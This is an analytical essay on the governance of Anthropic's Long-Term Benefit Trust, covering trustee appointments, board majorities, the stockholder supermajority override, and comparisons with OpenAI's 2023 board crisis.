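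Legal scholars had doubts about the public benefit corporation before OpenAI's crisis, and the Harvard Law Review chapter later applied those doubts to AI companies. Members of the public cannot sue, and stockholders' suits are weak because courts defer heavily to directors. Scholars therefore doubt that the law could hold directors accountable if they betrayed the people the company is supposed to benefit. Some also consider the form nearly redundant, because directors of ordinary corporations already have most of the same protection when they take such people into account.

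The redundancy argument is weakest when someone tries to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run it. He may be overstating this, since Delaware courts have sometimes let ordinary boards turn down high offers in favour of a long-term plan. But once an ordinary board decides to sell control, it generally has to seek the best price it can get. Anthropic's directors could reject the highest bidder because they thought it would handle dangerous AI badly. People often worry that a large technology company might absorb Anthropic, so this freedom is probably the most useful thing its public benefit status gives it.

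Public benefit status does not seem to have alarmed investors. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that the status might lead some investors to discount the stock. But the final price of $83 was above the $70 to $78 range Anthropic had estimated the day before, and the company sold more shares than planned. Perhaps buyers thought it was growing fast enough to make up for any returns they might sacrifice. The price also fits the sceptics' view that directors will rarely use their freedom in ways that cost stockholders much.

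OpenAI's crisis is another reason not to rely on public benefit status, since OpenAI's directors had more legal freedom than that status gives and still gave in. Tallarita wrote in December 2023, with OpenAI in mind, that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" when companies need so much cash. The Harvard chapter puts more of the blame on employees and suppliers who stand to share in the profits.

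Two months before the crisis, Anthropic acknowledged the limits of public benefit status when it announced the Trust. It wrote that the status gave its board "legal latitude" to weigh the wider effects of a decision, such as whether to release a particular AI system. But the status did not align directors' incentives with the public's interests or make directors accountable to anyone except stockholders, who alone could elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic created the Trust to address these limits, but the Trust does not give the public any right to sue.

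## How the Trust chooses directors, and whom it has chosen

The trustees can also remove the directors they elect, but they do not run the company. When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it expected the trustees to stay out of day-to-day decisions and focus on rare events with major consequences. For example, they could make sure executives had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks before racing to release them.

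The Trust can therefore protect the public only as well as the directors it chooses do. How well it would withstand the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board depends on how freely the trustees choose those directors and whom they have chosen so far.

### How the arrangement works

Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, a type that Delaware allows. Its trustees serve a stated purpose, which mirrors Anthropic's own. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. The property in Anthropic's Trust is the Class T stock, which carries the right to elect certain directors and has no real economic value.

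The Trust Agreement, the contract that sets the Trust's internal rules, gives the right to enforce the Trust's purpose to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The three are lawyers who helped Anthropic design the arrangement. Anthropic and its stockholders have more reason to sue trustees for neglecting profits than for neglecting the public.

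The Trust was to elect one, then two, then three of Anthropic's five directors as time passed or the company raised enough money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. It phased in this power because it wanted time to correct the design and thought that young companies often work best with few people to satisfy. Investors who bought in from 2023 onwards got a seat of their own. Anthropic then raised money so fast that these steps came early. Time, which reviewed the company's incorporation documents, reported that the Trust would gain its second seat in July 2024 and its third that November.

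Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, according to the company. Time credited the choice to Anthropic's executives, but this makes little difference, since two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sat on the board. Trustees serve one-year terms. The sitting trustees choose new ones, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Anthropic pays trustees only for their time.

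The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain major actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, the charter's examples include handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Notice doesn't let the trustees block anything themselves, but it gives them time to act through their directors. Under a separate agreement, they can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

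### The trustees since 2023

The first trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises governments; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems acting as their developers intend; Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action; and Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures, a foundation that supports effective altruist projects.

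The two trustees with the most expertise in AI risk left first. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had been pressing Anthropic for details about the Trust, learned of Matheny's departure only months later. In a comment on his post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), he called it "maybe quite concerning" if nobody with similar expertise replaced them.

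For more than a year nobody replaced them. Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, became the fourth trustee in June 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined and that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, followed on 9 July. Cuéllar left the Trust in August to become Anthropic's head of global affairs. On 21 October the company announced the appointment of Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. That brought the Trust to four members, with one seat open, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

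From December 2023 until then, the Trust never had its full five members, and Shah is the only original trustee left. The current trustees know a great deal about global health, national security, economics and science, but none has made a career of AI safety. Shortly before Stubbs joined, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, wrote on LessWrong that the trustees could represent foreign policy and economic disruption well, but were weaker on alignment and on the danger of people losing control of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

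That criticism is fair, but a list of professions can mislead. Kingston noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. Cuéllar had helped lead California's working group on the most advanced AI models. Trustees can also take advice from specialists. But independent expertise would be most useful when Anthropic's own researchers disagreed with each other, and it is harder to see how trustees would then judge whether the specialists were right. Anthropic seems to agree that such expertise belongs on the Trust. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, puts AI safety first among the four fields in which trustees are meant to be expert.

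Cuéllar's move from overseeing Anthropic to working for it raises a different worry. He made the change after about seven months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The ban on owning equity is meant to keep trustees from gaining by pleasing the company, but a senior job there is also a gain. There is no public sign that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. A waiting period between the two roles would be an easy way to address the problem.

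### When the Trust's directors became a majority

Anthropic had planned for the Trust to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but it announced no election that autumn. In May 2024 Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic had not said whether the election had happened, or even who was on the board. Days later the company announced that the Trust had chosen Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data company Confluent. Some readers suspected the complaint had prompted the announcement, while others thought the timing was a coincidence.

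Kreps was supposed to be the fifth director, but Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the funder Open Philanthropy, left the board at the same time, so it still had four members. The table below shows how the board changed, using Kingston's dates for 2026.

| Date | Change to the board | Directors the Trust had elected |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Luke Muehlhauser and the investor Yasmin Razavi are the directors | 0 of 4 |
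| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins; Muehlhauser leaves | 1 of 4 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 of 5 |
| 13 February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, joins | 3 of 6 |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joins | 4 of 7 |
| 22 May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 3 of 6 |

When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust "now make up a majority of the Board". This was about 17 months after the Trust gained the right to elect three of five directors, but within the four years Anthropic had promised. The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned. His seat was still empty on 7 October 2026, according to loops, who also found that the chief executive normally breaks ties on the board. So for at least four and a half months, the Trust's directors could not outvote the others even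 if they all agreed.

In its October filing, Anthropic described the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. That count includes vacant seats, so it reflects the trustees' right to appoint a majority, which they can exercise by filling the vacant seat.

Even the 38 days are open to dispute, because Anthropic did not say who had chosen Liddell when it announced his appointment. Kingston at first inferred that the Trust had. After an exchange with Stein-Perlman, Kingston thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei toward the Trust's majority. On this account, control of her seat had passed from common stockholders to the Trust in November 2024, and the trustees had left her there. The majority would then have included Anthropic's president, who is the chief executive's sister.

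The better evidence suggests that Liddell is a Trust appointee. According to loops, the charter that Anthropic amended in September 2026 gives the Trust four seats, common stockholders two and preferred stockholders one. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold the common seats and Razavi the preferred one, so Liddell's seat is one of the Trust's. But the charter could have assigned the seats differently in April, so this does not fully settle what Anthropic meant then.

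The original plan was for the Trust to fill the new seat and eventually take over Muehlhauser's and Daniela Amodei's seats. By October 2026 the board had grown from five seats to seven, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, held one that the Trust did not control. Enlarging the board therefore seems to have given the Trust its majority without the trustees having to decide whether to replace her.

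### Formal power and actual influence

Only the trustees can vote the Class T stock. The chief executive and the investors have no say over who fills the Trust's seats, unless a large enough supermajority of stockholders changes the Trust itself. Yet the trustees have chosen directors any fast-growing technology company would want. Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have all held senior jobs at large companies, and none is known for work on AI safety. This led some people to suspect that Anthropic's leaders were steering the choices.

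People in the safety community argued online in 2025 about how much power the Trust had, when Kreps and Hastings were the only directors it had elected. Critics accepted that the Trust had formal control but doubted that it had much actual power. They thought Anthropic's leaders might have as much influence over appointments as the trustees did, and compared this to Altman's influence over who sat on OpenAI's board after his return. As evidence, they pointed to the empty seats, the long delays, and directors who had other full-time jobs and no background in AI safety.

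Defenders of the Trust replied that the leaders did not control appointments and at most had influence, and only as far as the trustees trusted their advice. The defenders added that the trustees had no deadline for filling a seat, and that it was normal to take a few months to find the right person. Another participant pointed out that a body like this can keep a list of emergency appointees and still reasonably wait for a better candidate.

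The defenders were right about the law, and the point about emergencies is a good one. If the trustees have somebody ready, an empty seat does little harm on an ordinary day. But they would need to know that an emergency was happening, and they depend mostly on Anthropic to tell them. Most have demanding jobs elsewhere. They could ask for almost any information, but they would have to know what to ask for. At OpenAI, the independent directors acted only after Sutskever, an insider, had spent months collecting evidence and brought it to them.

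The defence that the delays were normal is weaker. Boards often leave seats open, and the critics agreed that the Trust might be behaving as such bodies usually do. But they objected that the usual standard is far too low for a company developing something its founders consider so dangerous. Anthropic made much the same argument when it announced the Trust. It expected ordinary corporate governance to serve the public less well the more a company's actions affected outsiders, and thought AI might affect them more than anything before it.

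The names alone can't show whether the trustees chose independently. Trustees who deferred to Dario Amodei might have elected these four directors, but so might independent trustees who thought that a company growing this fast needed people who had run large organisations. Anthropic quoted Shah crediting Bahl and Robinson with the work of appointing Kreps and Hastings, but one would expect Shah to say that in either case. The election of a director whom Anthropic's leaders had opposed would be much better evidence of independence. Nobody has reported one, though such a disagreement would probably stay private.

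Some of the relevant terms were also private. loops found that the charter refers to a Voting Agreement, which Anthropic had not published as of 7 October 2026 and to which the Trust appears to be a party. loops speculated that this agreement might oblige the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. If it does, the defenders' main argument would fail.

On the public evidence, the trustees probably choose from candidates whom Anthropic's leaders also like. That doesn't mean the leaders control the choice, since a trustee who lost confidence in them could vote differently. The critics suggested several ways to make that easier. A member of Anthropic's alignment staff could work for the Trust instead of the company and report to it directly. At least one trustee with relevant expertise could do the job full time. Dario Amodei could also promise not to manoeuvre against the board if it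 tried to remove him. The first two would reduce the trustees' dependence on the company for information, which seems a bigger weakness than the empty seats.

### Could Anthropic's board fire its chief executive?

In November 2023, Brian Israel told worried investors, in Time's paraphrase, that "What happened at OpenAI can't happen to us." That was true on the weekend of the OpenAI crisis, mainly because the Trust had not yet elected any directors and Dario and Daniela Amodei held two of the four filled seats, so the other two directors could not have outvoted them. Israel had given a different reason.

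Israel's stated reason was the directors' fiduciary duty to stockholders. To test that reason, suppose that in October 2026 a senior researcher had brought Anthropic's directors a memo like Sutskever's, with evidence that the chief executive was lying to them. If the Trust's three directors had wanted to fire him and the other three had not, the motion would have failed. The trustees could then have filled the empty seat with somebody who took the evidence seriously, and the Trust's four directors could have removed the chief executive. If one of the four had hesitated, the trustees could have replaced that director too.

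Fiduciary duty would not forbid any of these steps, so the claim is wrong if it means that Anthropic's directors could never suddenly fire the chief executive. If they couldn't, the Trust's power to elect and remove most of the board would matter very little.

The duty hardly affects whether Anthropic's board could carry out a firing, but it makes the board more likely to back down afterward. Directors who had to weigh what stockholders were about to lose could not easily answer a threatened collapse as Toner did. Most would look for a settlement, probably sooner than OpenAI's board did.

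That prospect reassures investors but worries people whose main fear is dangerous AI. If the directors fired a chief executive for insisting on releasing an unsafe model and the staff threatened to leave, the directors' duty to consider the stockholders would give them a respectable reason to bring the chief executive back.

Both groups may overrate the duty, however. Time concluded that the Trust's directors would in practice face similar incentives to the rest of the board. Defenders of the Trust objected in 2025 that this confuses duties with incentives, since an outside director probably has a much smaller financial stake than the chief executive. That is fair, but the ban on owning a stake, as Anthropic has described it, covers the trustees and not the directors they elect. Those directors also answer to the trustees, who can remove them at any time but are not known to have removed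 anyone. Stockholders who objected to a decision would have to win a difficult lawsuit. If the trustees were willing to use their power, the threat of removal should influence a director more than the distant prospect of losing in court.

Israel's reassurance may have done some harm. The critics in the 2025 argument pointed out that a board's power depends partly on whether people expect others to obey it, as OpenAI's directors found out. Employees and investors who have heard Anthropic's own lawyer say that its board could never do such a thing will be more willing to resist if it tries.

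The directors' backgrounds support his prediction better than his legal argument does. The people the Trust has elected know how large companies work, so before removing a chief executive they would probably take legal advice, prepare the main business partners and have a successor ready, none of which OpenAI's board managed. The experience that critics count against them would make a firing less chaotic, and perhaps more likely to last. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would recognise a dangerous model, or would fire a successful chief executive for releasing one.

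## How stockholders could change the Trust without its consent

When Anthropic announced the Trust, it disclosed that stockholders could change the Trust or its powers, including its power over the company's board, even if the trustees objected. This override requires a supermajority, a share of the votes well above half. For three years after the announcement, outsiders tried to find out how large that share was and who could supply it. The answer matters even if nobody uses the override, because trustees may avoid a decision that they expect would lead stockholders to take away their powers.

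### What Anthropic disclosed before OpenAI's crisis

Anthropic called the override a "failsafe" in its September 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company wanted a Trust that nobody could easily undo when the stakes were high, but doubted that anyone could get such a new structure right on the first try. It expected to make most changes with the trustees' agreement. The supermajority required for an override would rise as the Trust gained board seats, since by then the company would have more experience and more would be at stake.

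That October, Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the Trust, described three ways to make a major change. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on it. The trustees and the directors could also agree on it, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Without either agreement, a supermajority of stockholders could act alone, though neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the percentage required. The same procedures applied to the Trust Agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company.

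In an online discussion of the announcement, at least one reader thought the override was a reasonable compromise but knew of no public information about the size of the supermajority, or about other ways to reduce the Trust's powers. The question attracted little attention then. As Time observed, the corporate governance of AI companies seemed an obscure subject until OpenAI's board fired Altman.

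The override predates the crisis that made people care about it. Harvard researchers Fried and Reiter date it to June 2023, five months before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman.

### Stein-Perlman's complaint

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (May 2024) argued that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. He wrote that nobody could judge stockholders' power to override the Trust without knowing what percentages of shares it required, and that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough to reach them easily. Even if stockholders never used this power, he added, the threat of it could stop the trustees from acting against stockholders' interests.

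Stein-Perlman accepted that somebody might need power over the Trust in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate. But he objected to the secrecy, and asked Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement or at least let an auditor read it and report back.

He also suspected that Anthropic kept the terms secret because they were weak and would make the company look bad, since publishing a few percentages would have taken very little effort. One reader suggested that the terms might instead be strong, and that Anthropic might not want to remind investors and staff of the chaos at OpenAI. Another replied that the major investors surely knew the terms already. That is probably true, but it doesn't cover employees, customers or future investors. Companies also routinely keep contracts private, so the secrecy was weak evidence either way.

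Stein-Perlman's post raised the possibility that anyone who read the documents would see at once that the Trust had no real power. He could check this at least in part, and did so the following month. He mentioned OpenAI's crisis only in a comment under the post, when raising the broader worry that real power in an AI company may not match the documents.

### Whether Amazon and Google could vote

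Within days, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time that neither Amazon nor Google owned voting shares, so neither could elect directors or count towards the supermajority. Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought, carried no votes either. According to a person familiar with the matter, Amazon and Google each owned less than 15% of Anthropic.

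Israel was almost certainly right about the votes. The charter at the time had a separate class of non-voting preferred stock and excluded it from every vote count that affected the Trust. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus still described a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", a description that fits both companies. Those shares generally gain votes when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so although Amazon could not vote against the Trust, it could sell stock to someone who might.

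Leaving out those shares also meant that the supermajority represented a smaller part of the company than its percentage suggested. If 30% of a company's shares carry no votes, 85% of the votes come from just under 60% of the shares. The remaining investors and the founders each had a larger share of the votes than of the company. After Israel's answer, Stein-Perlman asked who owned the voting shares and how that could change.

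### The percentages in the 2024 charter

Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware in June 2024 and published the stockholder votes needed to amend its provisions on the Trust in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). Stockholders could approve a change through either an overall vote or a group vote, in which three sets of holders each had to approve separately. The required percentages rose in November 2025, a year after the phase-in of the Trust's board seats ended.

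| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall vote** | at least 75% of all votes | at least 85% of all votes |
| **Group vote:** founders' voting common stock | a majority | at least 75% |
| **Group vote:** Series A preferred stock | a majority | at least 50% |
| **Group vote:** other voting preferred stock | a majority | at least 75% |

Preferred stock is the kind that outside investors usually buy in a startup, and Series A is the stock Anthropic sold in its first large funding round, in 2021. The overall vote excluded the Trust's own Class T stock and the non-voting shares. The Series A requirement became slightly easier to meet in November 2025, when it fell from more than half to half.

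An example with invented holdings shows how the two kinds of vote differ. Suppose a company with this charter has 100 votes, of which the founders hold 36, Series A investors 12, later investors 40 and employees 12. The table gives the fewest votes in favour that would pass a change by the group vote.

| Holders | Votes held | Needed until November 2025 | Needed from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
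| Founders | 36 | 19 | 27 |
| Series A investors | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Later investors | 40 | 21 | 30 |
| Employees | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 47 | 63 |

Before the thresholds rose in November 2025, 47 votes out of 100 could have changed the Trust's rights in Anthropic if the right stockholders cast them. That is less than half, although the requirement was called a supermajority. Stein-Perlman described the earlier thresholds as "pretty low." The group vote now takes 63 votes and the overall vote takes 85.

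Protecting the Trust requires the ability to block both the overall vote and the group vote. From November 2025, 16 votes can block the overall vote. The group vote fails if the founders withhold 10 votes, the Series A investors withhold 7 or the later investors withhold 11. Founders with 16 votes can therefore protect the Trust without help, and so can later investors with 16. The Series A investors can block the group vote, but their 12 votes are too few to block the overall vote. The employees cannot block either vote alone, but all of the employees and all of the Series A investors together have 24 votes, enough to block both.

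The separate vote for Series A holders could have protected the Trust, because some of them came from the safety community. A comment under Stein-Perlman's post lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, among the 2021 investors. But in the overall vote, Series A stock counted like any other, and its share of the total would have shrunk with every new funding round.

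### The founders' likely veto

Anthropic's actual shareholdings were not public, but its founders could probably have blocked an override in early 2026. Fried and Reiter cite a report that each of the seven founders owned about $7 billion of stock when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Together they would have owned about 13% of the company. If more than about 14% of all shares carried no votes, which seems likely given what Amazon and Google held, that 13% would have carried more than 15% of the votes, enough to block an 85% vote. The group vote was even easier to block. If the seven had equal stakes, any two of them held more than a quarter of the founders' stock.

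People in the safety community mostly worried that outside investors would use the override against Anthropic's leaders and the Trust together. On these figures, investors probably could not do that while the founders defended the Trust. A dispute between the trustees and the founders would have been more dangerous, since the founders could then have voted for the override. OpenAI's crisis was that kind of dispute, with the chief executive, the investors and nearly all of the staff opposing the board. If the same groups had opposed the Trust at Anthropic, they might well have reached 85%.

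### The board's vote

The charter also required at least 75% of the board to approve any amendment to its provisions on the Trust. If the Trust's directors held three of five seats, an amendment would need four votes (75% of five is 3.75), so at least two of the Trust's directors would have to agree.

In June 2024 this rule gave the Trust no protection, because the Trust had elected only one of four directors and the other three made up exactly 75% of the board. The protection grew as the trustees filled their seats. If Anthropic kept the rule when it enlarged the board to seven, a change would have needed six votes, including those of at least three of the Trust's four directors. The trustees could also have dismissed a director who planned to vote for the change, if they learned of the plan in time.

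Stockholders also could not have outnumbered the Trust's directors by adding seats. According to Fried and Reiter, the charter barred any change in the number of directors without the Trust's consent unless the Trust got at least half of the new seats. Adding two seats to a board of five would take the Trust from three of five to four of seven, and adding two more would take it to five of nine. Its share of the board would fall with each addition but always stay above half.

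Stein-Perlman thought the 75% rule would protect the Trust very well against changes to the charter once the Trust had its board majority. But Anthropic had announced an override that needed no consent from the trustees, while the charter appeared to require votes from directors whom the trustees could dismiss. Stein-Perlman wrote that if Anthropic meant the charter, its description of the override was "odd and misleading". He guessed that Anthropic might have meant the Trust Agreement instead.

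### What stayed hidden

That guess looks right. The amended charter that loops read in October 2026 had no provision that let stockholders override the Trust. Even converting the Class T stock into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shares. loops concluded that the mechanism for dismantling the Trust had to be in the Trust Agreement, which was still private.

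Instead of amending the charter, stockholders could use the Trust Agreement to change who the trustees were or how they had to vote, leaving the Class T stock and its board seats untouched. Any new trustees would have the same power to elect and remove most of the board. Because Morley and colleagues had described one set of procedures for all the documents, the stockholder percentages in the Trust Agreement were probably the same as in the charter. But they had described the override as a vote of stockholders alone, so the Trust may not have had the protection of a board vote. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that the charter answered only part of his question. He thought most of the power Anthropic and its stockholders had over the Trust would come from the Trust Agreement, which he couldn't see.

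Stein-Perlman was especially worried by a clause in that document that let Anthropic and some long-standing stockholders enforce the Trust, which sounded to him like an easy way to subvert it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum offered a more ordinary explanation, that a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to take its trustees to court, so somebody else needs that right. The commenter was still unsure whether the right extended to dissolving the Trust. Another commenter suggested that the minimum holding period for stockholders might be there to stop a corporate raider from buying shares, forcing a change and selling at a profit.

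Stein-Perlman also couldn't work out from public information who held the votes, because some of the stock from Anthropic's Series C round carried votes and some did not, and he could not tell which investors had which. The stock could also change hands, and Anthropic had to notify the Trust only if the stock being sold or transferred carried at least half of all votes, and then only five days in advance. He would have preferred a 2% threshold, though he admitted that he did not know how much that would burden the company.

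### Where he softened

Stein-Perlman became less worried as he learned more. In June he said that finding nothing bad in the charter was a small reason to think better of the Trust. Then, in a comment under his post on the charter, he reported that an independent person had told him the enforcement clause was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. He had not verified this and remained "somewhat suspicious". After trying to work out the shareholdings, he tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable".

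He reduced his demands to two. He wanted Anthropic to commit to announcing major changes to the Trust promptly, and to publish the Trust Agreement or let an outsider he trusted read it under a confidentiality agreement. He said none of this was a high priority, but he was annoyed that Anthropic had boasted about the Trust without justifying the boast.

His new view of the thresholds depended on guesses about share ownership. But he had been the Trust's most persistent public critic, and he moved towards Anthropic's position on the two points he could investigate. The worst possibility, that a simple majority of investors could cancel the Trust at will, looked unlikely after June 2024.

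### Whether the Trust was powerless

The argument about the word "powerless" had begun the month before, when nobody outside Anthropic knew the percentages. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* agreed with many of its points but called the title a huge overstatement, because powers with legal and political limits are still powers. The critic would have called the Trust powerless only if investors could trivially stop it from doing its main job, for example by a simple majority vote, and put the chance of that below 5%.

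Stein-Perlman replied that, on the public evidence, investors might well "hold an axe over the Trust". The trustees might improve the board slightly, investors might abolish the Trust, or the trustees might resign in protest. In each case the investors would get their way on anything important, so "maybe powerless" seemed fair to him.

Another participant asked whether OpenAI's board had been powerless to remove Altman. The critic answered that the board had a real legal power to do so, and that the firing might have worked in slightly different circumstances. As evidence, the critic pointed to prediction markets, where people bet on future events. For much of that week, traders put the odds of Altman's quick return well below even. The other participant replied that these odds showed only the traders' uncertainty. The board might have been bound to lose because of facts the traders did not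 know, such as the strength of Altman's position with Microsoft.

That answer is right about the markets, since a bettor's uncertainty does not show that a different outcome was possible. Toner's later testimony is better evidence and gives the critic some support, because it suggests that the directors might have held out if Microsoft had not offered to hire everyone. But Microsoft started preparing the offer within a day of the firing and had strong reasons to make it, so circumstances would have had to be quite different for Microsoft not to make it.

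The critic also compared the Trust to a US president, whom nobody calls powerless merely because Congress can override a veto. The other participant accepted the comparison but replied that a president really is powerless to veto anything when opponents hold a disciplined supermajority in Congress. The critic conceded that such a president could be powerless to get a specific result, but said this was far from having no power at all.

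By this point they disagreed mostly about a word. Both sides accepted that the Trust had a formal power and that a large enough group could take it away. The critic was right that "powerless" is the wrong description for a body that can elect most of a company's directors, but Stein-Perlman's point about the effect of a threat holds whatever one calls the Trust. Trustees who back down early leave no public trace, so from outside, a Trust that never opposed the stockholders because it agreed with them would look the same as one that was afraid to oppose them. The lack of any known use of the override is therefore very little evidence of how independent the trustees have been.

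The threat restrains the trustees only if stockholders could carry it out. That takes 85% of the votes, so the trustees could safely ignore the threat if the founders or another large group would refuse to join in. It would be a serious constraint in a dispute where the trustees had no allies among the voting stockholders. In practice, they probably had a lot of freedom except on questions that united stockholders, where they had little.

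Ozzie Gooen, commenting on the same post, objected more generally that few boards are very effective, especially in extreme cases, and that their effectiveness is hard to judge from outside. He thought people should therefore expect such structures to be mediocre without significant evidence otherwise, even if a company would find that evidence hard to provide. This seems a sensible starting point. The percentages are evidence that the Trust was not weak by design, but not that the trustees would use their power well.

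### The case for an override

In May 2026 Fried and Reiter defended the override, which they call a "kill switch", from the investors' side. They call the trustees "guardians", people who appoint their own successors and can put a company's mission ahead of its investors. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may defeat their own purpose by doing too much. Critics usually warn that guardians will do too little, because they have no incentive to resist founders, investors and employees who hold stock, and Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen too.

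They found only three companies where such guardians had a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades any conflicts stayed private. In July 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever then faced boycotts, lawsuits and withdrawals by several US states' funds, and lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 it gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories Israel controls, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

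Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors nearly wiped out investors, but Altman ended up still in charge and several safety-minded people were gone. They think Anthropic is much less likely to repeat this, mainly because its trustees know that stockholders can remove them. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) reported for Fortune that Fried expects the trustees to drop any plan that investors strongly oppose.

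This is Stein-Perlman's worry presented as an advantage. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the override also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. But they expect stockholders to hold back when humanity really is at risk, either because stockholders would not want to stop the trustees or because they would fear public criticism and government intervention. They think stockholders would be most likely to use the override against trustees widely seen as unreasonable.

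That assumes people would agree about when the danger was real. The hard cases for Anthropic are more likely to involve uncertain evidence of danger and a delay that costs billions. The stockholders judging whether the trustees were being unreasonable would be the people losing the money, and they could decide in good faith that the evidence was too weak. A high voting threshold helps because it lets a minority who take the risk seriously block a change to the Trust.

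The history also suggests that removing the override from Anthropic's documents would not make its trustees safe, a less comforting conclusion than the one Fried and Reiter draw. Neither Unilever nor OpenAI's investors had an override, but they had enough money and leverage to defeat guardians who had full legal protection. Removing Anthropic's override might only make a conflict messier. But three companies are very few to generalise from, and Fried has served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to one of the disputes the paper covers.

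Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do the public much good in any case, because rivals without guardians would quickly take up whatever profitable work those companies gave up.

Fried and Reiter also describe a limit on the Trust that needs no stockholder vote. Under the charter they read, some board decisions required approval from either a director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the directors. A Trust majority of four directors out of seven (57%) or three out of five (60%) could not have passed these decisions alone. The 61% threshold looks chosen to prevent that. The list of decisions was in a private contract with investors, and Fried and Reiter warned that it could in theory have covered every major decision, leaving the Trust's directors able to block major decisions but not to make them alone. loops found that the charter amendment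 of September 2026 had dropped this rule, although the contract might still have given investors similar rights.

Fortune's headline about a safety mission that "Wall Street can veto" went further than the paper. Stockholders could change or end the arrangement, but they had no vote on individual safety decisions. On the 2024 percentages, they probably couldn't have changed or ended it without the support of several founders.

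Fried and Reiter described the supermajority as "unspecified" almost two years after Stein-Perlman had published the charter's figures. They may have meant the figure in the Trust Agreement, which outsiders could not yet check. Anthropic published that agreement on 26 October 2026, among 33 exhibits filed with its prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). By then the company was about to adopt new voting rules for its stock market listing. As Mowshowitz read them, those rules let the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

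## Pressure that needs no vote: money, computing power, staff and government

Even if stockholders could never override the Trust, Anthropic would still face the kinds of pressure that OpenAI's board gave in to, from a supplier and from employees with valuable shares. Anthropic also rents its computing power and depends on researchers who could leave together. In 2026 the US government put pressure on Anthropic too, and it can punish a company without owning any of it.

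### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

In 2024 Dario Amodei told Time that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic were "worlds apart" from Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. Microsoft had a right to 49% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its $13 billion, while Amazon and Google held minority stakes without votes. He was right about ownership, but Microsoft's claim on profits did little to bring Altman back. Its control of OpenAI's computing power mattered more, and Anthropic's commitments to its own suppliers have since become very large.

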